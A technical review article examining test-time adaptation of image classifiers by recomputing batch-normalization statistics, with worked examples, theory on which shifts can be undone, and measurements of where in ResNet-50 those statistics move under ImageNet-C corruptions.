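# Low-level feature statistics and where test-time adaptation works

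## What is claimed, and how normalization statistics are recomputed

Test-time adaptation changes a trained model using the unlabeled data it receives in use. Its simplest form for image classifiers keeps every learned weight and replaces only the stored means and variances of the network's internal features, which many convolutional networks record during training and reuse afterwards. Recomputing these statistics on the new images requires no labels or further training. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested this on ResNet-50, a standard fifty-layer classifier, with photographs that a program had blurred, fogged or covered in noise. The network's mean corruption error fell from 76.7 to 62.2, on a scale where lower is better and the older network AlexNet scores 100.

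The same procedure helps much less with paintings, sketches and newly collected photographs. A common explanation is that noise, blur and weather mainly disturb low-level features (edges, colors and textures) in the layers nearest the image, where new means and variances can correct them. On this account, a sketch or an unfamiliar viewpoint changes object parts and shapes, which new means and variances cannot correct. The explanation is plausible, but it combines several claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all.

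### Channels and batch normalization

A color image enters a network as a grid of pixels with three numbers each. A convolutional layer slides a filter, a small patch of learned weights, across that grid and computes a weighted sum of the values under it at each position. The sums form a new grid, called a channel or feature map, with high values where the image resembles the filter's pattern (such as an edge at a certain angle or a spot of green) and low values elsewhere. A layer has many filters, so it produces a stack of channels, to which the next layer applies its own filters. Early layers therefore respond to small local patterns, and later layers combine them over larger areas of the image.

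Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that puts every channel on a common scale. Their purpose was faster training. While the early layers are still learning, the inputs to the later ones keep drifting, and the later layers must keep readjusting. A batch normalization (BN) layer takes a value $x$ from channel $c$ and returns

$$y = \gamma_c \, \frac{x - \mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta_c$$

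where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the channel's mean and variance and $\epsilon$ is a small constant for numerical stability. The scale $\gamma_c$ and the offset $\beta_c$ are learned along with the other weights, so that the network can represent anything it could have represented without the normalization.

The layer normalizes each channel with one mean and one variance. During training, it computes them over every position in the feature map and every image in the mini-batch, the set of images processed together. With 32 images and a map of 56 by 56 positions, each mean is computed from 100,352 values. Because the whole channel shares these statistics, the layer treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image, and it cannot adjust separately for a single image or for one corner of an image.

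At prediction time this arrangement has an awkward consequence: the label for one photograph would depend on which other photographs happened to share its batch. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the output to depend on the input alone. They therefore averaged the statistics over many training mini-batches and froze the result. With these source statistics in place, the whole BN layer reduces to one multiplication and one addition per value, $y = a_c x + b_c$, with

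$$a_c = \frac{\gamma_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad b_c = \beta_c - a_c \mu_c .$$

The frozen statistics are correct as long as new images produce the same channel means and variances as the training images. When they do not, the normalized values no longer have mean zero and variance one, and every later layer receives inputs on a scale it was not trained on.

### Replacing the stored statistics

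Suppose a filter in the first layer responds to bright patches, and its channel has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 over the training images. Three positions in one photograph have the values 2, 4 and 8. The learned scale is 1 and the offset is −1, and the usual rectifier then sets negative values to zero. Only the brightest patch produces any output.

Now a program brightens every image so that each value $x$ in this channel becomes $1.5x + 3$. The added constant moves the mean and the multiplication widens the spread, so the channel has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3.

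| Image and statistics | Channel values | Mean, standard deviation in use | Normalized values | Output after scale, offset and rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, source statistics | 2, 4, 8 | 4, 2 | −1, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Brightened, source statistics | 6, 9, 15 | 4, 2 | 1, 2.5, 5.5 | 0, 1.5, 4.5 |
| Brightened, recomputed statistics | 6, 9, 15 | 9, 3 | −1, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |

With the source statistics, the middle patch, which had no output before, now produces one, and the output for the brightest patch is four and a half times too large. Recomputing the statistics restores the original numbers exactly, because every value underwent the same multiplication and addition. It would not fully undo a change that treats some images or positions differently.

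In a full network, every BN layer makes this replacement. The second layer then computes its statistics from inputs that the first has already corrected, so a successful correction in an early layer leaves less to correct in later ones. A large displacement late in an unadapted network may therefore have only propagated from one that began near the image.

Published versions of the method differ mainly in how many target images they average over. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Practical Domain Adaptation*, called theirs AdaBN and computed each mean and variance over all images of the target domain, in practice with a running estimate. The prediction-time BN of Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, uses whatever batch is at hand and computes the statistics afresh for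 the next one. Schneider and colleagues allowed for small batches by mixing old and new, with a weight $w$ on the old:

$$w = \frac{N}{N+n}, \qquad \mu_{\text{mix}} = w\,\mu_s + (1-w)\,\mu_t, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{mix}} = w\,\sigma_s^2 + (1-w)\,\sigma_t^2$$

Here $s$ marks source statistics, $t$ marks statistics estimated on $n$ target images, and $N$ sets the weight of the source statistics, expressed as a number of imaginary training images. Setting $N$ to zero discards the source statistics, and a very large $N$ keeps them almost unchanged. In the brightness example, $N = n$ gives a mean and variance of 6.5 and partly corrects the three normalized values, to about −0.2, 1.0 and 3.3.

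The 62.2 quoted above comes from favorable conditions. Schneider and colleagues estimated the statistics on all 50,000 test images, with $N = 0$, separately for each type and strength of damage. Few classifiers in use will receive so many images with identical damage grouped together. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) still describes replacing stored statistics with those of the current batch as the first step of normalization-based methods, but it calls relying on a suitable batch size at test time unrealistic.

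### The test sets

Most of the evidence comes from seven test sets built around ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C by running the validation images through 15 corruption programs at five severities each. The programs imitate noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and changes of brightness) and digital damage such as pixelation and JPEG compression. The depicted objects and their labels stay the same, which makes this the cleanest available case of a change in recording without a change in content. To score a network, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the severities $s$ of a corruption $c$, divide by the same sum for AlexNet, and average over the 15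 types:

$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15} \sum_{c=1}^{15} \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Mean corruption error (mCE) is usually multiplied by 100, so one point is a hundredth of AlexNet's error. A fall of 14.5 points therefore does not mean that accuracy rose by 14.5 percentage points.

Stylized ImageNet (Geirhos et al., 2019) also starts from existing ImageNet pictures. A style-transfer network repaints them to look like various artworks, changing the texture and style but keeping the object.

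ImageNet-R holds 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, toys and tattoos. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) gathered most of them from Flickr for *The Many Faces of Robustness*. ImageNet's original annotators were told to accept only photographs, so a network trained on ImageNet has seen few such images. ImageNet-Sketch, from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, consists of sketch-like images and matches the ImageNet validation set in categories and scale. ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so agreement between results on the two sets is weaker confirmation than it would be if they shared no images.

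The remaining three datasets contain ordinary, unaltered images. Recht and colleagues built ImageNet-V2 in 2019 by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure as closely as they could. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies, so its difficulty comes from how they were selected. ObjectNet has 50,000 images in 313 object classes, 109 of which clearly correspond to ImageNet classes. Schneider and colleagues treat it as an example of a shift that varies from image to image.

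### How the idea developed

At the end of their 2015 paper, Ioffe and Szegedy said they planned to investigate whether a network could generalize to new data "with just a recomputation of the population means and variances".

Li and colleagues took this up a year later, hypothesizing that a network's weights store information about labels and its BN statistics store information about the domain. They had found that a linear classifier could identify which of two image collections a mini-batch came from, using the means and variances of a single layer. AdaBN was originally a method for adapting networks between collections of photographs, such as Amazon product pictures and webcam shots of the same kinds of object, rather than to noise or blur.

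In 2020, Schneider and colleagues and Nado and colleagues independently tested recomputed normalization statistics on ImageNet-C. Nado and colleagues observed that large systems already process predictions in batches for efficiency, which leaves a brief opportunity to measure the incoming data. They also warned that the method seemed to do less well under more natural kinds of shift. Schneider and colleagues concluded that if new means and variances restore much of the accuracy, the features the network relies on must still be present in the corrupted images, only displaced and rescaled.

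Neither paper explained why the benefit should depend on the kind of shift. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (Burns and Steinhardt, 2021) offered an explanation that most later statements of the low-level account resemble. In one of its examples, green suggests a frog, and then every image turns greener. Being somewhat green should no longer count as evidence for a frog, but being very green still should, and recentering the channel has this effect. In another example, blur weakens every edge, and dividing by the new, smaller standard deviation amplifies the remaining signal.

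From this, Burns and Steinhardt argued that recomputation mainly helps when local image statistics change. It can only adjust the features a network already computes, and evidence from Geirhos and colleagues suggests that ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture and style. Recomputation therefore mostly corrects for changes in texture and style, while a more abstract change may barely affect the activations. The argument depends on the claim that networks rely on texture and style, which was about the networks of the time. Burns and Steinhardt therefore limited their prediction to current models, and a network that depended less on texture might behave differently.

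Recomputation has since become a standard baseline. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compares it with Tent and EATA, which also update the network by gradient steps, on CIFAR-10-C, a small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C. *Adapting Without Gradients* (2026) matches the statistics of features extracted by a frozen network instead of those in BN layers, so the approach can be used in networks without BN.

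### Four claims that can fail separately

1. Synthetic corruptions do their harm mostly through channel means and variances. Schneider and colleagues argued for this, and *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) made a similar case when it attributed the lost accuracy to shifted "style information". The rival possibility is that corruption destroys the patterns the filters detect. No rescaling could then bring them back, and only different weights would help.

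2. These changes lie mostly in early layers. The first claim could be true and this one false, if statistics moved just as far near the output or if their movement there did more damage. Li and colleagues believed that domain shift affects shallow and deep layers alike, and AdaBN accordingly changes every BN layer. *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which attaches small trainable modules to a frozen network, leans the other way and interprets adaptation at the early stages as a correction of low-level features. Position and level are in any case different things, since a late channel can still respond to texture.

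3. Renditions, sketches and semantic shifts change higher-level features instead. The doubtful word is "instead". Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues describe the textures and local image statistics of ImageNet-R as unlike those of ImageNet, so a painting of a dog differs from a photograph at the low level too. A milder version would have renditions change both levels, with recomputation repairing only the lower one. ImageNet-V2 is another matter, because a faithful repeat of the original collection should leave little low-level change to repair. A small adaptation gain on paintings and a small gain on new photographs may have different causes.

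4. Layer-wise distances predict adaptation gain. The usual measure is a normalized Wasserstein distance, which expresses how far a layer's target means and variances lie from the source ones in units of the source standard deviation. Schneider and colleagues proposed it for estimating a network's error on a new corruption without labels. Adaptation gain is a different quantity, the accuracy after recomputation minus the accuracy before it, and a large distance could equally accompany damage that recomputation cannot repair. Distance can even arise without damage: if the target images happen to include only a few of the classes, late-layer means will move although nothing is wrong with the pictures.

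## Theory: which shifts a new mean and variance can undo

Recomputation reverses one family of shifts exactly, and Burns and Steinhardt identified it. Let $x$ be the grid of values that a channel produces for one image before the shift. The shift belongs to the family if, for every image, it turns that grid into

$$\hat{x} = a x + b$$

with the same two numbers $a$ and $b$ for all images and all positions. Each channel may have its own pair. In the earlier brightness example, $a$ was 1.5 and $b$ was 3.

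### The exact case

Suppose the channel has mean $\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$ on source images. After the shift its mean is $a\mu_s + b$ and, for positive $a$, its standard deviation is $a\sigma_s$. Leaving aside the small constant $\epsilon$, normalizing with these new values gives

$$\frac{(ax + b) - (a\mu_s + b)}{a\sigma_s} = \frac{x - \mu_s}{\sigma_s}$$

which is what the layer would have computed without the shift. A negative $a$ would leave every value with the wrong sign, and with $a = 0$ the channel would carry no information to recover. The target images must also have, apart from the shift, the same mix of content as the source images. Otherwise the new mean reflects the different content too.

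Some changes to pixels meet the condition in the first layer. A filter computes a weighted sum of pixel values, $\sum_j w_j p_j$. If a program replaces every pixel value $p_j$ by $a p_j + b$, the sum becomes

$$\sum_j w_j (a p_j + b) = a \sum_j w_j p_j + b \sum_j w_j$$

so the channel is scaled by $a$ and moves by a constant that is the same everywhere. A green cast that adds the same amount of green to every pixel also qualifies. The exceptions are pixels that would end up beyond pure black or white, and positions at the edge of the image where the filter overlaps the padding. Once the first BN layer has removed the shift, every later layer receives the inputs it would have received anyway.

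The correction has to come early, whatever the features represent, because a shift that was exactly reversible before the rectifier is no longer reversible after it. In the brightness example, the three outputs should have been 0, 0 and 1, but with source statistics they were 0, 1.5 and 4.5. No single multiplication and addition turns the second set into the first, because the rectifier had already cut off the negative values. Recomputing the statistics in later layers can only reduce the error.

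### Shifts that come close

Real corruptions rarely fit the formula exactly, but Burns and Steinhardt expected many of them to come close. In their examples, greener images raise a filter's mean response because a pattern becomes more common, and blurred edges lower the variance because a pattern becomes fainter.

This reasoning doesn't cover shifts that change some of a channel's responses more than others. A green cast adds the same amount everywhere to a green-sensitive channel. A lawn across the lower half of every picture can raise the channel's mean by just as much, but subtracting the recomputed mean then removes too little from the lower half and too much from the upper half. Blur removes fine detail more thoroughly than coarse detail, so a filter's response to a thin line may almost vanish while its response to a broad edge hardly changes. A single divisor can't correct both responses.

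In an appendix, Burns and Steinhardt bound the error for shifts of the form $ax + b + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a leftover with mean zero that never exceeds $r$ in size. If the leftover is uncorrelated with $x$, and $x$ is measured from the channel's mean, the recovered value $x'$ satisfies

$$|x' - x| \le 2|x|\,\delta + \frac{r}{a}(1 + 2\delta), \qquad \delta = \frac{r}{a\sigma_s} < 1$$

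If a shift halves the values of a channel with a standard deviation of 1, a leftover of at most 0.01 allows an error of at most 0.06 for a value one standard deviation from the mean. A leftover of 0.1 allows an error of up to 0.68, which is a weak guarantee. The ratio $r/a$ matters because recomputing the mean and variance amplifies the leftover along with the signal. The more a corruption has weakened a channel, the smaller the leftover needed to spoil the repair.

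### Recomputation as style transfer

Burns and Steinhardt also compared recomputation to style transfer, which repaints one picture in the manner of another. A program adjusts the pixels of a new image until a trained network's responses match the first picture in content and the second in style. The original method measured style by how strongly each pair of channels responds together. Four of AdaBN's developers, Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, proved that this amounts to matching the distribution of feature values in the two pictures. They then tried a cruder measure of the mismatch in a layer with $C$ channels:

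$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \left[ (\mu_c - \mu_c^{\text{style}})^2 + (\sigma_c - \sigma_c^{\text{style}})^2 \right]$$

A BN layer stores these means and variances, and matching them was enough to produce results that the developers judged reasonable by eye. Recomputation aligns them between two datasets, so Burns and Steinhardt suggested that it maps the style of the target images back to that of the source images.

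The comparison is loose, because style transfer aligns two single pictures, while recomputation aligns averages over many. Style in this sense is also not confined to early layers. Li and colleagues matched statistics at five depths of the network VGG-19 and found that the later layers captured coarser textures, because each of their values depends on a larger part of the image.

The style-transfer argument also rests on the texture bias that Geirhos and colleagues reported. When they showed networks pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, the networks tended to go by the texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this bias in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objecting that the texture in these pictures also covered the background and so took up more of the image than the shape did. A network may also prefer one cue when the two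 conflict without depending on it in ordinary photographs.

Burgert and colleagues therefore suppressed one kind of information at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when a smoothing filter suppressed texture. It kept 83% when they shuffled the pieces of a 3-by-3 grid, which breaks up the overall shape, but only 28% with a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up the shapes of parts. However, the treatments differed in strength. By the team's measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The experiment therefore doesn't cleanly show whether the network relies more on texture or local shape, but it makes it hard to argue that hidden layers encode little besides texture.

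Part of the argument still holds. The outline of an ear is a local pattern of edges, and blur and noise disturb it as they disturb texture. Recomputing the mean and variance could therefore repair local image statistics in general, whether or not the network uses them as texture. The claim that abstract changes barely affect the activations is harder to defend, because a network that depends on the shapes of parts will respond when those shapes change.

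Schneider and colleagues tested the role of texture bias more directly by adapting a ResNet-50 trained partly on stylized images, a method meant to reduce reliance on texture. If texture bias were the source of the benefit from adaptation, this network should gain little. It gained 7.9 percentage points on ImageNet-C, against 11.5 for the ordinary network, and slightly more than the ordinary network on ImageNet-R (4.4 against 3.9). The stylized network also started with a lower error on both sets, so it had less to recover. Texture bias may contribute to the benefit on corruptions, but most of that benefit remains after training meant to reduce the bias.

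Burns and Steinhardt recomputed the mean and variance on Stylized ImageNet, which a style-transfer network produced, and raised accuracy from 7.1% to 10.2%. They cite this 43% relative improvement as support for their account, but about nine images in ten remained misclassified. If recomputation worked as style transfer between datasets, Stylized ImageNet should be among its best cases, along with renditions such as paintings and cartoons. The affine condition suggests one reason the gain was small. The network imitated many different artworks, so each image has its own $a$ and $b$, and an average over all of them suits few images. The repainting may also have destroyed some of the patterns that the filters detect.

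### When the average misleads

A channel's mean is an average over unlike groups of values: different classes, different parts of the image, different kinds of picture. Let group $k$ make up a share $\pi_k$ of the source values and have the mean $m_k$, and let $\pi'_k$ and $m'_k$ be the same quantities on the target. The mean then moves by

$$\mu_t - \mu_s = \sum_k (\pi'_k - \pi_k)\, m_k + \sum_k \pi'_k\, (m'_k - m_k)$$

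The first sum comes from a change in how common the groups are, and the second from a change in the values themselves. Recomputing the mean subtracts the total of the two sums from every value, which is correct when the groups' shares stay the same and all groups undergo the same shift. Burns and Steinhardt constructed three cases in which this subtraction is wrong.

**Label shift.** Two equally common classes have values that follow the normal distributions $N(-2, 1)$ and $N(2, 1)$, where the first number is the mean and the second the variance. A classifier that goes by the sign of the value is wrong about 2.3% of the time. Now the negative class comes to make up 7/8 of the data. Nothing has happened to the values within either class, so the classifier is as accurate as before, but the overall mean is now

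$$\tfrac{7}{8}(-2) + \tfrac{1}{8}(2) = -\tfrac{3}{2}$$

Restoring the mean to zero adds 1.5 to every value. This moves the center of the negative class from −2 to −1/2 and raises its error to about 31%. Matching the variance as well doesn't change the error, because stretching the values around zero doesn't change their signs. If the negative class made up all the data, its center would land on the boundary and half of its members would be misclassified.

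The damage from label shift depends on how well a channel separates the classes. If a channel has the same mean for every class, label shift does not change its mean. Burns and Steinhardt therefore expected label shift to do more harm in late layers, where channels separate the classes better, and their experiments with subsets of classes supported this.

**Shifted positions.** In the next example, two coordinates stand for two positions in a feature map. The first follows $N(2, 1)$ for one class and $N(6, 1)$ for the other, and the classifier checks whether it exceeds 4. The second follows $N(4, 1)$ for both classes, and the classifier doesn't use it. The shift sets only the second coordinate to zero. This doesn't change the original classifier's decisions, but it lowers the mean over both positions from 4 to 2.

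The published calculation uses a variance of 1 before the shift and 1/2 after it. These figures omit the spread between the classes and between the coordinates, both of which a BN layer would include. Before the shift, the first coordinate has a total variance of 5 (1 within each class and 4 between them) and the second has 1. Both have mean 4, so the pooled variance is 3. After the shift, the mean of the squared values is $(21 + 0)/2 = 10.5$, and subtracting the squared mean leaves 6.5. Recomputation therefore turns the first coordinate into

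$$\tilde{x}_1 = \sqrt{\frac{3}{6.5}}\,(x_1 - 2) + 4$$

with a factor of about 0.68, where the published version has $\sqrt{2}$. The conclusion stands all the same. The lower class is centered on 2, which is exactly the new mean, so recomputation moves its center to 4 whatever the factor. That is the decision boundary, and the classifier now gets half of that class wrong.

Burns and Steinhardt tested the same effect on real images by blacking out a quarter of the image on each side, measured by width and height, which left the central 25% of the area visible. Recomputing the mean and variance lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 52.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and from 22.6% to 11.8% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

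The channel in the brightness example has mean 4 and standard deviation 2. If the border produces the value 0 over three quarters of the positions, the mean falls to 1 while the standard deviation happens to stay at 2. The source statistics would correctly normalize the central values 2, 4 and 8, which the border does not affect, to −1, 0 and 2. The new statistics normalize them to 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5.

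**Mixtures.** Groups can also exist within a class. Suppose half the values of one class come from $N(-9, 1)$ and half from $N(-1, 1)$, and the classifier is again correct on this class when the value is negative. If the first group then grows to three quarters of the class, the original classifier's error on the class falls from about 8% to 4%, because the values near −9 are easy to classify. But the mean falls from −5 to −7 and the variance from 17 to 13. Restoring both moves the center of the smaller group from −1 to about +1.9, which raises the error on the class to roughly 24%. Label shift plays no part here, because the example normalizes this class on its own. Burns and Steinhardt found a real counterpart in random cropping, which is used in training but not in testing.

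### Too few images

Even a shift of exactly the right form leaves a practical problem, since a mean from a handful of images is itself inaccurate. The mixing formula of Schneider and colleagues allows for this through $N$, which they call a pseudo-sample size. To find a good $N$, they considered a single channel with one normally distributed value per image, and asked how far the mixed statistics would lie on average from the true target statistics. They measured this by the squared Wasserstein distance, which here is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. With $w = N/(N+n)$ as the weight of the source statistics, its expected value is at least

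$$L = \left(\sigma_t - \sqrt{w\,\sigma_s^2 + (1-w)\,\tfrac{n-1}{n}\,\sigma_t^2}\right)^2 + w^2\,(\mu_t - \mu_s)^2 + (1-w)^2\,\frac{\sigma_t^2}{n}$$

The first term is the error in the standard deviation. The second is the part of the shift that remains because the new mean still includes some of the source mean, and the third is the sampling error of the new mean. The table gives the terms for eight target images, variances of 1 and a shift in the mean of 0.3.

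| $N$ | Weight of source statistics | Shift left uncorrected | Sampling error of the mean | Error in standard deviation | $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.004 | 0.129 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.001 | 0.055 |
| 64 | 0.89 | 0.071 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.073 |
| No adaptation | 1 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |

With eight images, fully replacing the source statistics is worse than keeping them unchanged, and an even mixture is better than either. By this formula, it takes twelve images for full replacement to become better than keeping the source statistics, and fewer if the shift is larger.

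If we ignore the small error in the standard deviation, the best $N$ is $\sigma_t^2 / (\mu_t - \mu_s)^2$, which is about 11 in this example. *Higher-Order Asymptotics of Test-Time Adaptation for Batch Normalization Statistics* (Kimura, 2025) derives an optimal weight that reduces to the same rule when the source statistics are exact and the data are symmetric, and adds a correction for skewed data. But the expected squared error of a weighted mean depends only on its bias and variance, so the rule without the correction is safer.

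Measurements on ImageNet-C partly follow the predicted curve. Schneider and colleagues found that, with batches of eight images, ResNet-50's mCE fell from 71.6 at $N = 1$ to 65.0 at $N = 32$, then rose to about 72 at $N = 256$. Even adapting to a single image helped at $N = 16$, lowering mCE from 76.7 to 71.4. However, the simple rule predicts that the best $N$ does not depend on the number of target images, whereas in the experiments it rose from 16 for single images to 128 for batches of 64. Real channels also average over many positions in each image, far more in early layers than in late ones, so eight images give more than eight values.

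The bound may leave out some reasons to keep source statistics. *Skeleton-Guided Progressive Test-Time Adaptation for Thin Curvilinear Structures* (2026) describes a method that also retrains each BN layer's scale and offset during use. The scale and offset are initially calibrated to features normalized with source statistics, so replacing the statistics at once may destabilize the first predictions. The method therefore treats the source statistics as a prior whose weight declines with the square root of the number of images seen, more slowly than it would with a fixed $N$. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* describes MixNorm, which instead predicts statistics for each image and refines them with a running average over earlier images.

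### Low-level shifts and uniform shifts

The condition for exact recovery depends only on the numbers in a channel, whatever they represent, so a low-level shift is not always recoverable. A black border changes only pixel values, yet recomputing the mean and variance made its effects worse. A stream of images that mixes noise, fog and blur is also low-level, but no single $a$ and $b$ describes it, and Schneider and colleagues found almost no benefit when they shuffled the corruptions in this way.

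A shift also doesn't have to be low-level for recomputation to undo it. Suppose a late channel responds to animal faces, and something about the target images weakens all its responses by 30%. Then $a$ is 0.7 and $b$ is 0, and recomputing the mean and variance restores the channel as completely as it would an edge detector. Such cases are probably rare. A new viewpoint or an unfamiliar subtype changes responses where the object is, and by different amounts in different images, whereas a corruption program usually applies one operation to the whole picture. This difference may explain much of the low-level account's success, because most shifts that researchers call low-level happen to be ones that a program applied uniformly.

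The gain in accuracy from new statistics depends on how much accuracy the shift removed, as well as on how exactly they can undo it. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* tested three methods, including plain recomputation, on 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Each method lowered accuracy in six or seven of them, mainly mild changes of brightness, fog, contrast and defocus blur on which the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate. Brightness is close to the exact case, but the network had lost little accuracy to it, and the new statistics introduced errors of their own. Noise fits the formula poorly because it adds a different random amount at every position, yet recomputation recovered an average of 25.9 points on it. Noise had reduced accuracy far more, so even a rough correction helped a great deal.

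## Measurements: where in the network the statistics move

The low-level account predicts that corruptions shift channel means and variances mostly in the layers nearest the input. Several groups have compared these statistics between source and target images at different depths, and their results disagree. The groups studied different distribution shifts and used different formulas for how far a layer's statistics move.

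### Distance formulas

To compare layers, Schneider and colleagues divide the squared Wasserstein distance by the source variance. For one channel, this gives the normalized distance

$$\widetilde{W}^2 = \left(\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s} - 1\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\mu_t - \mu_s}{\sigma_s}\right)^2 .$$

Suppose a channel has a source mean of 0.5 and a source standard deviation of 1, and the target images give a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The change in mean contributes $(1.1 - 0.5)^2 = 0.36$ to the squared distance and the change in standard deviation contributes $(0.6 - 1)^2 = 0.16$, for a total of 0.52.

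Dividing by $\sigma_s$ matters because channels differ in scale. Suppose one channel has a standard deviation of 10 and its mean rises by 1, while another has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its mean rises by 0.2. Relative to its usual spread, the first has moved by a tenth and the second by a factor of two. Without the division, the first contributes 1 to the squared distance and the second only 0.04. With it, they contribute 0.01 and 4. Schneider and colleagues warn that large-magnitude features dominate the undivided distance, for example in the first layer, which receives larger inputs. A drawback of the division is that a channel that hardly varies on source images has a tiny $\sigma_s$, so even a slight movement counts as a large one.

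Most of the other studies use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one distribution serves as a substitute for another. Its value depends on which distribution comes first, so they add the two directions. For one channel with normally distributed values, the sum is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_s^2} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_t^2} + (\mu_t - \mu_s)^2\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_s^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}\right) - 2\right].$$

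The two formulas can rank the same shifts differently. The table keeps the source mean at 0.5 and the source standard deviation at 1.

| Target mean | Target standard deviation | Normalized Wasserstein, squared | Symmetric KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 1.25 |
| 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.17 | 67.2 |

The Wasserstein distance is the same whether a channel's distribution narrows or widens by 0.4. The KL divergence is more than twice as large for the narrowing, and it becomes enormous when a channel almost stops varying. A blur that flattens the responses of edge detectors would therefore produce a much larger KL divergence than noise that widens them.

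### Corruptions in ResNet-50

Schneider and colleagues made the most thorough measurement on corruptions. They collected statistics from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 under 95 conditions of ImageNet-C: the 15 standard corruptions and four held-out ones (speckle noise, saturation, Gaussian blur and spatter), each at five severities.

They split the network into stages of only a few BN layers each, because every BN layer changes the inputs to the next. They ran all 50,000 images through the first stage once for each of its BN layers, updating the statistics on each pass, and then sent the outputs to the next stage. After the repeated passes, the second BN layer in a stage has statistics from inputs that the first has already corrected, so the statistics of a late layer describe the inputs it receives in an adapted network.

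They compared these statistics with the source statistics using the Wasserstein distance, its normalized version, and the Jeffrey divergence, which is half of $D$. The unnormalized Wasserstein distance produced a different profile from the other two, but by all three measures the shift was mainly in the first and final layers.

The statistics moved most visibly in the downsampling layers. Each block in a ResNet adds its input to the result of its computation. At the start of a new stage, the number of channels changes, so a separate convolution with its own BN layer converts the input to match the result. ResNet-50 has four of these downsampling layers, one per stage.

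Schneider and colleagues concluded that ImageNet-C contains both superficial shifts, such as changes in brightness and contrast, which the first layers can correct, and more "high-level" shifts, which only later layers can correct. This counts against the claim that the changes lie mostly in early layers, and the evidence comes from corruptions, where the low-level account should be strongest. Class frequencies cannot explain the changes in later layers' statistics, because ImageNet-C contains the same photographs as the clean validation set.

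The number of channels complicates the comparison between early and late layers. The published formula sums over a layer's channels, and the description mentions averaging over layers and corruptions but not over channels. ResNet-50 has 64 channels in its first BN layer and 2,048 in its last downsampling layer. If every channel moved by a squared distance of 0.1, the first layer would total 6.4 and the last downsampling layer 204.8. If the plotted values are such totals, similar values for these two layers would mean that the average squared distance per channel was 32 times as large in the first layer, which would support the early-layer claim. But the number of channels does not explain the whole profile, because the downsampling layers stood out even though the last BN layer of each block has as many channels as the downsampling layer in the same stage.

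The conclusion also treats the position of a shift as evidence of its level, although late channels can respond to texture too.

### Can a late shift be inherited?

In an unadapted network, a shift in an early layer's statistics also shifts the statistics of later layers. The stage-by-stage procedure largely prevents this, because each BN layer restores its channels to the source mean and variance before the next BN layer collects its statistics.

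That does not guarantee that the next layer's statistics will match. Each of its values is a weighted sum of several incoming channels, and the variance of a sum depends on how those channels vary together. For two channels with correlation $\rho$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2) = w_1^2\sigma_1^2 + w_2^2\sigma_2^2 + 2 w_1 w_2\,\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2 .$$

Suppose two channels each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 on clean images, and the next filter subtracts one from the other. Its output has a variance of $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. If noise removes the correlation, the output has a variance of 2, even though recomputation has returned each input channel to variance 1. The standard deviation has grown by a factor of 1.41, which alone gives a squared normalized distance of 0.17. The rectifier can also shift the statistics after recomputation. It cuts off negative values, so the mean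 of its output depends on the whole shape of its input distribution, and recomputation corrects only the mean and variance.

Damage to edge detectors can therefore shift the statistics of later layers, even when every layer in between has been adapted. It can also weaken responses to whole objects. If noise has obscured the whiskers and the outlines of the ears, a late channel that responds to cat faces will have a lower mean over the cat pictures, even though the cats are the same and the noise damaged only low-level features. The distances that Schneider and colleagues found in late layers are compatible with both this explanation and their own.

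Nado and colleagues recorded the output of every normalization layer in a small network, ResNet-20, on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C. When the layers used source statistics, many activations fell outside the range seen in training. Recomputing the statistics on the corrupted images brought the distributions much closer to those of the training images, both in hidden layers and near the output.

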